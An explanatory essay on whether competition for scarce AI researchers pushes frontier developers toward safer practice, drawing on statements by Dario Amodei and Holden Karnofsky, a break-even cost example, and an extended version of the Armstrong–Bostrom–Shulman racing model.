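# Can competition for AI researchers push developers toward safer practice?

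## The two races and the market for AI researchers

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, capital, computing power and staff. Fairly few researchers know how to train the most capable models, and some of them would rather work for a company that takes the dangers of the technology seriously. People in the industry disagree about whether that preference affects how developers behave. Some argue that a developer with a better safety record hires better researchers, which forces its rivals to improve their own records. Others argue that competition for customers, money and the technical lead pushes every developer towards less caution, whatever its employees want.

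A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Safer practice* means the steps such a company takes, at some disadvantage to itself, to reduce serious harm from its models: testing, safeguards against misuse, security against theft, outside review, and delay. Statements about safety do not count, although they may well affect who applies for a job.

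A *race to the top* is competition in which being safer brings an advantage, so rivals become safer. For example, when restaurants display hygiene ratings on their doors, diners avoid those with poor scores, and the owners clean their kitchens to win them back. In a *race to the bottom*, being less safe brings the advantage, so rivals become less safe. For example, when haulage firms compete for a delivery contract on price alone, a firm that makes its drivers skip rest breaks can bid lower, and the careful firms then have to copy it or lose the work.

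The direction of a race depends on what brings an advantage and on whether the people who give that advantage can see what they are rewarding. The restaurant owners need not be better people than the hauliers. Without ratings on their doors, restaurants would compete on price and speed, and a dirty kitchen might even help them. Careful hauliers would have the edge if customers could see crash records and turned away the worst firms. In AI, customers, investors and job applicants may each reward something different, so both races can run at once, and the practical question is which has the stronger effect.

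### How the phrase entered AI

Both expressions are older than the AI industry. Within the industry, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the main company that talks about a "race to the top." Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was vice president of research at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. He left at the end of 2020 with a group of colleagues who became his co-founders. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations in early 2025, he said the group had noticed that models kept improving as their builders added computing power and data, and expected this to continue until the models mattered for economies and national security. He said they left because they did not feel that OpenAI's leaders were serious enough about building such models carefully. This is Amodei's account, and the two companies now compete directly.

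Amodei explained the idea more fully in 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, where he calls the race to the top Anthropic's "theory of change". In his account, a company adopts a safer practice and stays competitive, and the practice appeals to customers, the public and people choosing where to work. Rivals copy it, some because the example inspires them and some because they do not want to look irresponsible. The first company then loses its advantage and has to come up with something new. His main example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model. Anthropic kept a team on it for years without any commercial use for the results, and he says other companies then set up their own teams.

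On this view, it does not matter who wins either race. If a rival copies a good practice and beats Anthropic with it, Amodei counts that as success. In a race to the bottom, "we all lose" regardless of who wins.

Amodei wants rivals to copy actual safety practices, not just the appearance of them, and he trusts researchers to tell the difference. Yet when he describes why he left OpenAI, he asks how safety can be more than something a company talks about because it helps with recruiting. So he assumed that talk about safety attracts recruits. That supports the idea that researchers care about safety, but a developer that can attract them with talk has less reason to adopt safer practices.

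Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" as one of the company's seven official values and adds that "the market agrees", so the slogan is also part of its recruitment. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, quotes the chipmaker Nvidia, which accused Amodei of lobbying for rules that would stifle open-source rivals and said that this was no race to the top. Nvidia has its own stake as a champion of open-source models, but its accusation shows that companies may see a rival's safety proposals as barriers to entry.

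In September 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published an essay that asked for outside evaluators with employee-like access to AI companies, common safety standards and international coordination on the pace of progress. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, and the companies kept launching products in October. Those products were a cheaper model, a new interface and a workplace agent, so they are little evidence of bad faith about slowing the most capable systems. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's later filing to investors as a commitment to accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but to slow down only if the whole industry does.

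The likely reason is the *safety tax*, AI researchers' term for the speed, money or performance that a developer gives up by adopting a safer practice. Giving evaluators desks in the building is a modest tax, but slowing research could be ruinous if rivals do not slow down too. Amodei's example of a tax that Anthropic accepted is the first version of Claude. The company held it back for roughly six months, not long before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure of the model's safety properties and did not want to start a race. He told the CFR audience that he thought the delay had "real commercial consequences". He was answering a question about marketing and offered the story as proof of sincerity, but the commercial loss is plausible because the delay let OpenAI release first.

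### Ways in which safety could pay

A race to the top can start only if something offsets that tax. Customers might prefer a model that behaves predictably. Regulators might go easier on a company with good controls, or require its rivals to adopt the same ones. Investors may value a company more highly if they think it is less likely to cause a disaster. Reputation also matters, since it influences all three groups. Finally, researchers may be more willing to join, and slower to leave, a developer whose conduct they approve of.

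Anthropic mentioned most of these channels when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. The company warned that if its models develop faster than its safety measures, this could lead to safety incidents, regulatory intervention or reputational harm, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). Anthropic also listed failing to keep key staff as a risk. Companies that sell shares in the United States have to disclose what might hurt them, and Anthropic's list runs to 93 pages, so the inclusion of a risk doesn't show how much it matters.

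One of the warnings is a problem for the reputation channel. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any developer's frontier model could damage the reputation of the whole industry, including Anthropic's own business. To that extent developers share a reputation, so a careless developer benefits from some of the trust that careful ones have earned, and its accidents hurt them too. Anthropic, which set out to start a race to the top, also warned that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

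It is hard to tell how investors affect developers' safety practices. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which under Delaware law must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. People who buy the shares accept that arrangement, but it is unclear whether they would pay extra for it.

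Developers cannot share talent as they can reputation. A researcher works for one developer at a time, so the developer that attracts her gains what the others lose. The discussion here focuses on talent and covers the other channels where they reinforce or counteract its effect.

### The market for researchers

Only a few companies employ researchers to build frontier models. IBTimes Australia names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as the leading rivals of late 2026. Meta recruits from the same pool, and Chinese developers are close behind. Amodei told the CFR audience that until the Chinese company DeepSeek caught up, three to five companies could produce frontier models, all of them American. A researcher who objects to one employer but wants to do this work therefore has only a handful of alternatives.

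Nobody knows how many such researchers there are, and guesses differ by several orders of magnitude. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave both ends of the range in one interview. *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) quotes him as saying that companies were betting on a "medium-sized handful of people" to find the remaining ideas on the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He then added that tens or even hundreds of thousands of people could probably do this kind of work. The larger number may be right, but Altman had a motive for giving it, because Meta was making enormous offers to his staff that summer and an employer in that position would like replacements to seem plentiful.

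There is a firmer count of a related group, researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, puts their number at 25,677 in 2025. In a sample of more than 10,000, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, which would put the total working in the United States at around 8,700. But a conference paper does not show that its author could run a frontier training project, and the count may not include researchers whose employers keep their work secret. It is therefore a better guide to how many people developers can recruit from than to how many can already run such a project.

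Money is a large part of the reason there are so few. When Amodei's group at OpenAI was measuring the early trends, a model cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, which an academic grant could cover. By early 2025, he said, the industry was reaching costs of between $100 million and $10 billion. Almost nobody outside the developers can practise at that scale, and practice seems to matter most. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Amodei attributed a lead in training methods more to better infrastructure, better data and "trade craft" than to any secret technique. People learn trade craft on the job, so the obvious place to find someone who already has it is another frontier developer.

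Immigration rules narrow the supply further. IBTimes Australia cites a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, the American visa for skilled workers, and a suspension of green-card filings by Microsoft and other employers. These rules matter in AI research because 57% of the elite authors earned their first degree in China, according to Carnegie Endowment.

Raw ability is less scarce than experience, though. Anthropic says about half of its technical staff had never worked in machine learning before they joined, and the company has hired many physicists because Amodei thinks they learn fast. A developer that loses experienced people can train new ones, but the training takes time, which sets the developer back in a race.

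Revenue per employee gives a rough idea of what staff are worth. Anthropic's was $6.6 million over twelve months, up from $1.4 million a year earlier, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). This is an average, and a good part of it comes from using rented computers, so it doesn't show how much any one researcher adds. Amodei thinks a hundred excellent and committed people are better than a thousand of whom only two hundred fit that description. If he is right, losing a few such people can hurt a developer far more than the headcount suggests.

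### Safety researchers, capability researchers and everyone else

Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up from about 940 some 21 months earlier, according to the company's filing, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Many of them do no research. Anthropic and OpenAI together employ about 800 engineers who work inside customers' businesses, according to a count in Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers* based on LinkedIn profiles and recent acquisitions. Sales, policy and operations staff may also have strong views about safety, but a developer can replace them more easily than it can replace someone who knows how to train its next model.

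*Capability researchers* make AI models more capable. *Safety researchers* study how to make models behave as their makers intend and how to tell when a model is dangerous. There have never been many safety researchers. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated that the equivalent of about 400 full-time people worldwide were working directly to prevent an AI catastrophe that would threaten humanity's existence. The estimate is almost four years old and covers only work on the gravest risks, so it is a poor guide to the field's current size.

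Safety researchers probably care most about an employer's safety record, since they have made the subject their career. But capability researchers produce the technical lead, and a developer could lose its whole safety team without its next model getting any worse at writing code. A careless developer would therefore lose little if only safety researchers avoided it, but it could lose its place at the frontier if capability researchers did too.

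Some research serves both safety and commercial purposes. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training then pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Amodei and his colleagues at OpenAI took it up partly as safety work, and it is now a standard step in making a model useful enough to sell. Safety researchers who produce methods like that are worth more to an employer than one would guess from their job title.

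### What a choosy worker can do

Suppose a researcher would accept $900,000 from a careful developer as readily as $1 million from a careless one. The $100,000 gap is her *compensating differential*, the difference in pay that makes a worker indifferent between a job with a feature she likes and one without it. The careful developer can hire her for less, or win her at equal pay. Estimates of whether real researchers have such a gap, and how large it is, depend on the kind of evidence used. Surveys measure *stated preferences*, what researchers say they would choose, while their actual choices show their *revealed preferences*. Surveys can overstate the gap because respondents don't have to give up any pay.

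Even a large differential does not necessarily make any developer safer. Workers who care about safety may gather at some employers and those who do not at others, without any employer changing its practices. Economists call this *sorting*. From outside, it can look much like the early stage of a race to the top, because in both cases committed people join the safer company. Sorting may also make the companies they leave less safe, because fewer people remain there to object.

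The economist Albert Hirschman described two ways of putting pressure on an organisation. Employees can leave or refuse to join, which he called *exit*, or object from inside, which he called *voice*. Amodei chose exit, and said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that arguing with someone else's vision is "incredibly unproductive". But in the same interview he credited people who had used voice at rival companies, pushing their employers to match Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy that ties safeguards to the risks of its models. Voice probably has the most influence when it comes from someone who could quickly find another job. By October 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) was describing elite researchers in open revolt at their companies. Anthropic also plans to give its employees a formal voice through a special class of shares, with votes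 limited to certain matters and no economic rights.

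## The case that talent rewards safer developers

The argument that competition for researchers makes the whole industry safer rests on five premises:

1. Enough of the researchers whom developers value care about safety to choose or leave an employer over it.
2. Those researchers can tell which developer is safer.
3. Losing them costs a developer more than the safer practice would.
4. The developer responds by changing its practice, rather than by paying more or talking more.
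5. Rival developers respond by copying the practice.

All five must be true for developers in general to become safer. If one is false, researchers' preferences may still have some other effect.

### What follows if a premise is false

If too few researchers care, a careless developer loses only a few people and replaces them. Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's team for keeping future, much more powerful AI systems under control, is a well-known early example of a researcher who left over safety. He resigned in May 2024, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month to do almost the same job. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, took the move as a sign that a developer's commitment to safety might start to matter in hiring. But Leike was a safety researcher, so his choice is weak evidence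 of what people who make models more capable would do. The revolt of elite researchers that Curi described in October 2026 is a sign of wider concern, although people who rebel inside a company have not yet left it.

If researchers care about safety but can't tell which developer is safer, they reward the one with the better reputation. The cheapest way to recruit them is then to publish impressive policies and give good interviews. A developer that spent the money on dull security work instead would get no credit for it, and conscientious researchers would work for whichever developer seemed most careful, even if it wasn't.

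If a developer would lose more by adopting a safer practice than by losing the researchers who want it, it lets them leave. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who led the team with Leike, resigned in the same month. OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had lasted less than a year and, according to Lazzaro, had never received the resources OpenAI promised it. The departures looked bad for OpenAI, but it did not rebuild the team under new leaders.

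A developer can also keep its researchers by paying them more instead of becoming safer. Suppose a researcher would give up $100,000 in pay to work for a careful developer, which offers her $1 million. A careless developer can win her with a little over $1.1 million, which may be far cheaper than delaying a model. Developers already attract researchers with "ever-growing pay packages", according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), and Lazzaro mentions reports of packages as high as $10 million in 2024. Merely talking about safety would cost a developer even less, and could also keep researchers as long as they believe it.

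If one developer becomes safer and the others don't copy it, the main effect is that researchers who care about safety move to that developer. It could still do some good if it served much of the market.

### Holden Karnofsky's version

Holden Karnofsky gave one of the fullest statements of the argument in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025 by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Karnofsky co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in early 2025, where he advises on preparing for the risks of more advanced AI. In the interview, he described three strategies for a company at the frontier.

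A company can develop safety measures and make them cheap enough that other companies adopt them. It can also start a race to the top, in which it gets "recruiting benefits or other benefits" from being responsible and its rivals have to compete on responsibility. Finally, it can study how advanced models behave, in tests and in ordinary use, and publish what it finds, which can help even if no other company changes.

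A company can export only the safety measures it has already invented. But if companies race to the top by competing for staff on how responsible they are in general, Karnofsky said, rivals may come up with measures that Anthropic has not thought of.

He also thinks that recruitment helps a company bear the safety tax. A company with better researchers can put part of its effort into safety and still keep up, and that effort attracts more such researchers. He thinks many of Anthropic's best people are there because they want to take on the tax. He said that some good managers, similarly, would not want to run a company whose safety record made them uneasy.

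That loop can also run in reverse. A developer that falls behind has less to offer people who want to work on the most capable models, and as they leave, it has less spare capacity for safety work. Karnofsky came close to saying this when he argued against slowing down alone. He said Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it did so, partly because they could more easily hire people who "want to be on the frontier and want to win", and he expects those rivals would fill most of the gap. Researchers therefore reward speed as well as safety, and a developer can't count on a safety practice to attract talent if that practice would make it fall behind the frontier.

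Karnofsky is well placed to know why people join Anthropic, but he has a personal and financial interest in the company, and his account is one it would like recruits to hear. His wife is Anthropic's president and a co-founder, and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put the family's stake at tens and conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky brought up the marriage himself before making his case, called the worry about money "totally legitimate", and told listeners to weigh his arguments rather than trust him.

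He is optimistic that researchers can tell which company is safer. He said he would never ask a recruit to rely on a single policy or governance rule, because a company may later decide that a promise was a mistake. He would instead go through 20 things that Anthropic has done more responsibly than its competitors, and he thinks people outside the company can judge such things from the news. Recruits have reason to be cautious about the list, since he would be choosing the examples.

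Karnofsky hopes that press coverage will change how employees feel about their employers, and so affect which companies attract talent. Wiblin offered xAI as a counterexample. In mid-2025 an update led the company's model, Grok, to identify itself as Hitler and make antisemitic remarks. The press reported it, and as far as Wiblin could tell, xAI went on hiring. Karnofsky replied that xAI does take some safety measures and has a safety policy, and that some companies will always do less than others. His reply is fair if the aim is to make the industry somewhat safer on average, but he also concedes that a developer can fail publicly and still hire enough researchers to compete.

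The argument affects where individuals should work. Karnofsky suggested that of every ten highly sought-after people who care a lot about safety, eight or nine should join the most responsible company they can find, and one or two should go somewhere worse. If more than half of the best of them went to the worst companies, he said, the incentives would reverse, because careless companies would have the recruiting advantage. Wiblin put more weight on speaking up from inside, and wanted every company to have at least a few people who could raise concerns and argue for cheap safety measures.

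Karnofsky had another reason for doubting that plan. He said companies tend to move capability researchers into safety work when safety researchers leave. If so, a safety researcher who joins a careless company may only free someone else to make its models more capable.

### Telling employers why

A developer that loses a candidate over safety may not know why. If it assumes that its offer was too low, it will offer more money and leave its practices alone. Amodei tries to fix this by asking people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026). He said that "after that's happened five times, the other company gets really sick of it."

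A rival has some reason to discount these messages. New hires know what their new chief executive would like to hear, and safety is a more flattering motive than money. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public made hundreds of people millionaires, so a rival may suspect that new hires who cite safety came partly for the shares.

An anonymous employee of one AI developer has written more detailed advice for candidates. The employee advises them to make requests after receiving an offer but before accepting it, because by then the company has decided that it wants them. A candidate should tell the recruiter that she is keen but has a few doubts, and ask for changes such as a larger safety team, independent audits, or a board with real power. If she declines, she should explain which of these decided it. The recruiter then has to explain the loss to a manager, and a repeated complaint should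 eventually reach someone who can act on it. If she accepts, she should publicly praise whatever the company does well, so that others see what attracts people.

The employee claims to have seen candidates win concessions this way and to have heard recruiters say that such requests influence a company's strategy. The employee admits that this evidence is anecdotal, and the advice does not describe any particular concession.

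The method works best when many candidates ask for the same few things, and it depends on developers continuing to hire people who ask. The employee thinks they will for now, because people who understand how powerful AI could become also tend to worry about it, so it is hard to hire people who understand this but don't worry. If that connection weakened, developers could start screening out people who worry, and the requests would then change who gets hired without changing the developers' practices.

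Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* gives a similar account of why developers give way to pressure. Wiblin thinks developers fear that their staff will decide "they're the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep people. He also thinks many people in these companies want to do the right thing anyway. Outsiders can't easily tell the two explanations apart, since a developer that gives way looks much the same whether its leaders were frightened or persuaded.

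### How much power researchers have

Researchers can pressure a developer only if it would struggle to replace them. In *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings essay, a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade argues that they are hard to replace. Most technology companies can choose among thousands of people for a typical role, but an accomplished AI technologist once told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The investor accepts that the number has grown, but still thinks very few people can extend what models can do, and puts the pay of standout researchers at $5 million a year or more. On this view, losing staff could be fatal to an AI developer.

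The figure of 100 is one person's memory of another person's guess, so it deserves little weight. The investor's list of how researchers have used their power is more useful. Researchers have opposed military contracts, asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate their company, and called for better protection of whistleblowers. When one board fired its chief executive, the staff threatened to quit en masse and got him reinstated.

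That last case is the clearest display of researchers' power on the list, but it is awkward for the argument. The company was OpenAI and the chief executive was Sam Altman. Helen Toner, a board member at the time, later said that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, as Lazzaro reported. Two later board members defended him as "highly forthcoming". Whoever was right, the staff used their leverage to restore an executive whom part of the board distrusted on safety. This suggests that researchers who can force a company to act won't always do so to make its practice safer.

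The investor concedes that this power has limits. Perhaps no single employee can stop a release, because the company's leaders control the budget for training. Some people have resigned after finding they could not change their company's direction, and the investor expects others to take their places. The investor therefore urges researchers to organise, for instance by electing a representative to the board or setting up a council to advise executives.

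Researchers who leave can also start their own companies, as Anthropic's founders did. The investor thinks such companies put pressure on the old employer by showing that a different approach can work. Each one also adds a competitor to the race.

### A break-even example

Whether losing researchers costs more than a safer practice is partly a matter of arithmetic. The figures below are invented, and they assume that the developer sets pay person by person. It gains from adopting the practice if

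f × d × N × W + V > C

N is the number of researchers, W is their average yearly pay, f is the share who care about the practice, and d is the fraction of their pay that those who care would give up to work for a developer that adopts it. The product of these four is the yearly saving on pay. V is the yearly value, after their pay, of the better researchers whom the practice attracts or keeps, and C is the yearly cost of the practice.

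Suppose the developer has 1,000 researchers who earn $1.5 million a year each. If 30% of them care about the practice and would give up 10% of their pay for it, the developer saves $150,000 on each of 300 people, or $45 million a year. (The 10% is a guess, though economists have measured such sacrifices in other fields.) If the developer's annual revenue is $50 billion and the practice costs 1% of that, or $500 million, lower pay covers less than a tenth of the cost. Better hires would have to add more than the remaining $455 million for the practice to be profitable.

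Even if the 300 researchers who care all worked for nothing, the developer would save only $450 million, which is less than the practice costs. If all 1,000 researchers cared, each would have to give up a third of her pay to cover the cost.

Even the $45 million saving is a high estimate, because the developer would have to pay each researcher the least she would accept. If it has to pay everyone the same for the same work, it must offer enough to attract the last person it needs. If only 300 of its 1,000 researchers care about safety, that person probably doesn't, in which case the saving disappears and the researchers who do care get full pay from an employer they like.

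The developer could recover the $455 million more easily through what researchers produce than through lower pay. The sum is less than 1% of the developer's revenue, and one good idea about training might be worth that much. If the practice attracted 50 better researchers, each would have to add about $9 million a year more, after pay, than the person the developer would otherwise have hired. Companies that offer $10 million for one researcher evidently believe that the value of researchers' work can differ by about that much. It is much less certain that a safer practice would attract 50 such people. The talent argument therefore depends on how much better the hires are, and hardly at all on whether they will work for less.

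The argument is also much stronger for cheap practices. A $40 million outside testing programme would recover its cost through lower pay alone, if the developer really could set pay person by person. A delay that cost 10% of revenue, or $5 billion, would break even only if each of the 50 better hires added about $100 million a year.

Once every developer has adopted the practice, it no longer helps any of them recruit, but they all still bear the burden of it. A developer that expects its rivals to copy the practice within months therefore has less to gain from going first. The practice may survive anyway, because the first developer to drop it would lose researchers to the others. For that developer, V is the value of the researchers it would lose.

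Karnofsky favours cheap measures too, partly because of his experience with farm animal welfare. Open Philanthropy funded campaigners who asked food companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. Many agreed quickly, since the change was cheap and protests were bad publicity. He put adherence to the pledges at about 50%, maybe more. He told 80,000 Hours that AI developers might need even less pushing once someone has worked out a cheap measure, because they already compete for talent by claiming to care about safety. But he said such measures would not make the risk really low, because that would require everyone to follow the same rules, which requires governments.

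Competition for talent may also favour the kinds of safety work that people notice. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) thought that a better reputation for safety would "probably" help a company attract talent and customers. They did not test this, and the surveys they cited covered the general public rather than researchers. They also sorted 80 safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and found that about 39% were on improving the use of human feedback, which also has commercial value. They found only one on building deliberately deceptive models to study them, and did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to do such work.

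A year later, Karnofsky described the study of such models as practical, active work. Delaney and colleagues had left the values of employees and leaders out of their analysis because it was unclear how those values would affect the choice of research. The analysis may have missed, among other things, researchers who simply wanted to do the work.

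## The case that market pressure dominates

Even if researchers care about safety and can tell which developers are careful, a developer may decide that it can't please them and still compete. People who expect this have three independent reasons. Competition may punish caution more than researchers reward it. Developers may be able to replace anyone who objects. And a developer that attracts researchers with its reputation for safety may set them to work on more powerful models, which speeds up the race.

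### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions lower its score, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

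A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If a team cuts its safety a little, it is more likely to win, but its victory is more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the level of safety at which no team would gain by changing its own choice, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The calculation is short when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A small cut of size x raises the team's chance of winning by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds x to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is 1/n of the time with n equal teams. The gain and the loss balance when

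s × e / μ = 1 / n, which gives s = μ / (e × n)

If the answer is above 1, every team chooses complete safety.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. If the five teams minded losing half as much (e = 0.5), each would choose 0.4 and the chance would fall to 60%. A higher μ also makes the race safer, because when teams differ a lot in skill, skimping on safety is less likely to change who wins. These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure μ or e for real companies.

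Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks to compensate. If they all know everyone's capability, the leading team always wins, and its safety level is the gap between its capability and the second team's, divided by e. A leader with a rival close behind therefore takes few precautions. The case where teams know each other's capability is probably the closest to the real industry, because developers publish their models' test results and can try each other's products.

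Extra teams usually add to the danger too. The exception is a race in which skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, adding teams makes it more likely that the winner is a strong team, which had no need to take risks.

### Adding researchers to the race

Armstrong and colleagues left the job market out of their model. It is simple to add, although the extension that follows is not theirs. Suppose that each unit of safety attracts researchers whose work is worth t units of capability. A team's score is then

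c − s + t × s = c − (1 − t) × s

Only the order of the scores matters, so when t is below 1, dividing them all by 1 − t doesn't change who wins. The result is c / (1 − t) − s, which is the original race with capability counting 1 / (1 − t) times as much. If researchers offset half of the score a team loses to safety (t = 0.5), capability counts double. A team can still raise its score by cutting safety, but it gains less. At t = 1, safety no longer lowers a team's score. Above 1, safety raises it, so competition pushes teams to be safer.

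The table gives the chance of disaster with and without this effect, for μ = 1 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, t = 0 | Two teams, t = 0.5 | Five teams, t = 0 | Five teams, t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 33% | 83% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Competition for researchers reduces the danger in every case, but most of the danger remains when there are five teams. It removes the danger altogether when there are two teams that know nothing about each other, because the small gain from cutting safety is no longer worth the risk.

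The effect of hiring also depends on where the researchers come from, because hiring from a rival weakens that rival. In a race between two teams, if each unit of safety draws researchers worth k from the rival to the safer team, the hiring shifts the gap between them by 2k in the safer team's favor. Safety then improves that team's position in the race when k is above one half. With five teams, if the other four lose researchers equally, the hiring shifts the gap with each of them by only 1.25k.

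For real developers, t varies from one safety practice to another. It may be above 1 for cheap outside testing and far below 1 for a year's delay. If a practice drives away more talent than it attracts, t is negative, and the job market adds to the pressure to neglect safety.

### When the market rewards safety anyway

The racing model assumes that coming first is worth a great deal, which may not be true. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI, point out that companies often do well by entering a market late. Late entrants can build on the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the rules are clear. If the same is true in AI, developers have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. The researchers do not claim to know whether it is, and they describe their paper as an analysis of the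 more pessimistic scenarios.

They also doubt that the race has an end. Developers may compete indefinitely to stay ahead, so a company that falls behind with one model can recover with the next. That makes losing less terrible than in Armstrong's model, but the pressure remains because closely matched companies still want to move fast.

Drug companies gain a lot by reaching the market early, yet they don't compete to do the least testing. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers make a dangerous drug very expensive for its maker. Markets can reward the right amount of safety when a company and its customers know how risky the product is and the company bears the cost of any harm.

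AI meets these conditions poorly. Customers can't inspect a model for hidden dangers, and even its developer may not understand why it behaves as it does. Many of the people it could harm never bought it. A large enough disaster would cost more than the company could pay, so the company has little financial reason to worry about the damage it couldn't cover.

Researchers could make up for some of these weaknesses. They know more than customers about how a model was built, and some of them care about people who will never use it. Askell and colleagues mention employees' concern about the social effects of their work, and warn that treating companies as if they wanted only profit can help make them that way. But they also list research talent among the scarce resources a company can secure by moving first.

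The same paper treats a race to the bottom as a *collective action problem*, in which every company would prefer that all of them were careful, but each expects to do better by being careless. To see what researchers might change, suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers earn 10 each if both are careful and 4 each if both are careless. If only one is careful, it earns 1 and its careless rival earns 11. Each developer earns more by being careless, whatever the other does, so both end up with 4.

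Now suppose that a careless developer loses researchers worth 2 to a careful one. When only one developer is careful, it earns 3 and its rival earns 9. Each developer should now be careful if it thinks the other is more likely than not to be careful. If its rival is careless, though, a developer still does better by being careless too, since it earns 4 instead of 3.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* suggests that developers build that trust by testing each other's models, telling each other about accidents and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. It also warns that they may hold back for fear of breaking competition law. Anthropic asked American regulators in 2024 to explain what the law allows. Agreements work better when someone can enforce them. Askell and colleagues contrast the American nuclear industry's inspection body, which is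 backed by a government regulator, with a less successful voluntary scheme in the chemical industry.

Another way to weaken the race is to have fewer developers. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the market for the most capable models to become concentrated, because the models are very expensive to train and talent, data and computing power are limited. They thought this might help safety, since competition can push companies to release products sooner and spend less on safety research.

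However, a researcher who objects to her employer's conduct needs somewhere else to go. If two developers remain, she has one alternative, and if they merge, she has none at the frontier. Concentration would therefore reduce both the pressure to race and the pressure that researchers can apply. Vipra and Korinek recommend that regulators keep the market open to new companies and make it easier for talent to move, which would preserve some of researchers' power even in a concentrated industry.

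### Replacing the people who object

Karnofsky thinks that competition for recruits can make developers more responsible, but he also thinks that the industry could manage without people who share his worries about AI. In July 2025 he told Wiblin that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who considers AI extremely dangerous, and wants the world to go much slower, stayed away from AI companies. Plenty of other people want to win, he said, and they would "snap up all the investment and capital and a lot of the talent". He would like AI to move more slowly, but he thinks that this way of slowing it would do more harm than good.

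Karnofsky's reason is that he doesn't see a collective action problem. Askell and colleagues believed that many companies would prefer to be more careful if their rivals were too, but Karnofsky thinks too many companies don't believe in the dangers, or don't mind them, and would race no matter what anyone else did.

If he is right, a modest reward from researchers does not change what the worst developers do. The teams in Armstrong's model fear a disaster, so they take slightly more precautions whenever precautions lower their score slightly less. A team that ignored the danger would care only about its score. If t were below 1, researchers would make up for only part of the score the team lost by taking precautions, so it would take none. If t were above 1, they would more than make up for the loss, and the team would take every precaution even if its chief executive thought the danger was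 nonsense.

Safety-minded researchers could slow the industry only slightly by leaving every company at once, as Karnofsky imagined, but they might change which company leads it by moving to a rival. An employer may therefore have reason to worry when they threaten to leave. Suppose five developers each have 1,000 equally good researchers, 200 of whom care strongly about safety. If all of those who care leave the industry, every developer has 800 left and none falls behind the others. If instead the 200 at one developer all join the same rival, their old employer has 800 and the rival has 1,200, or 50% more.

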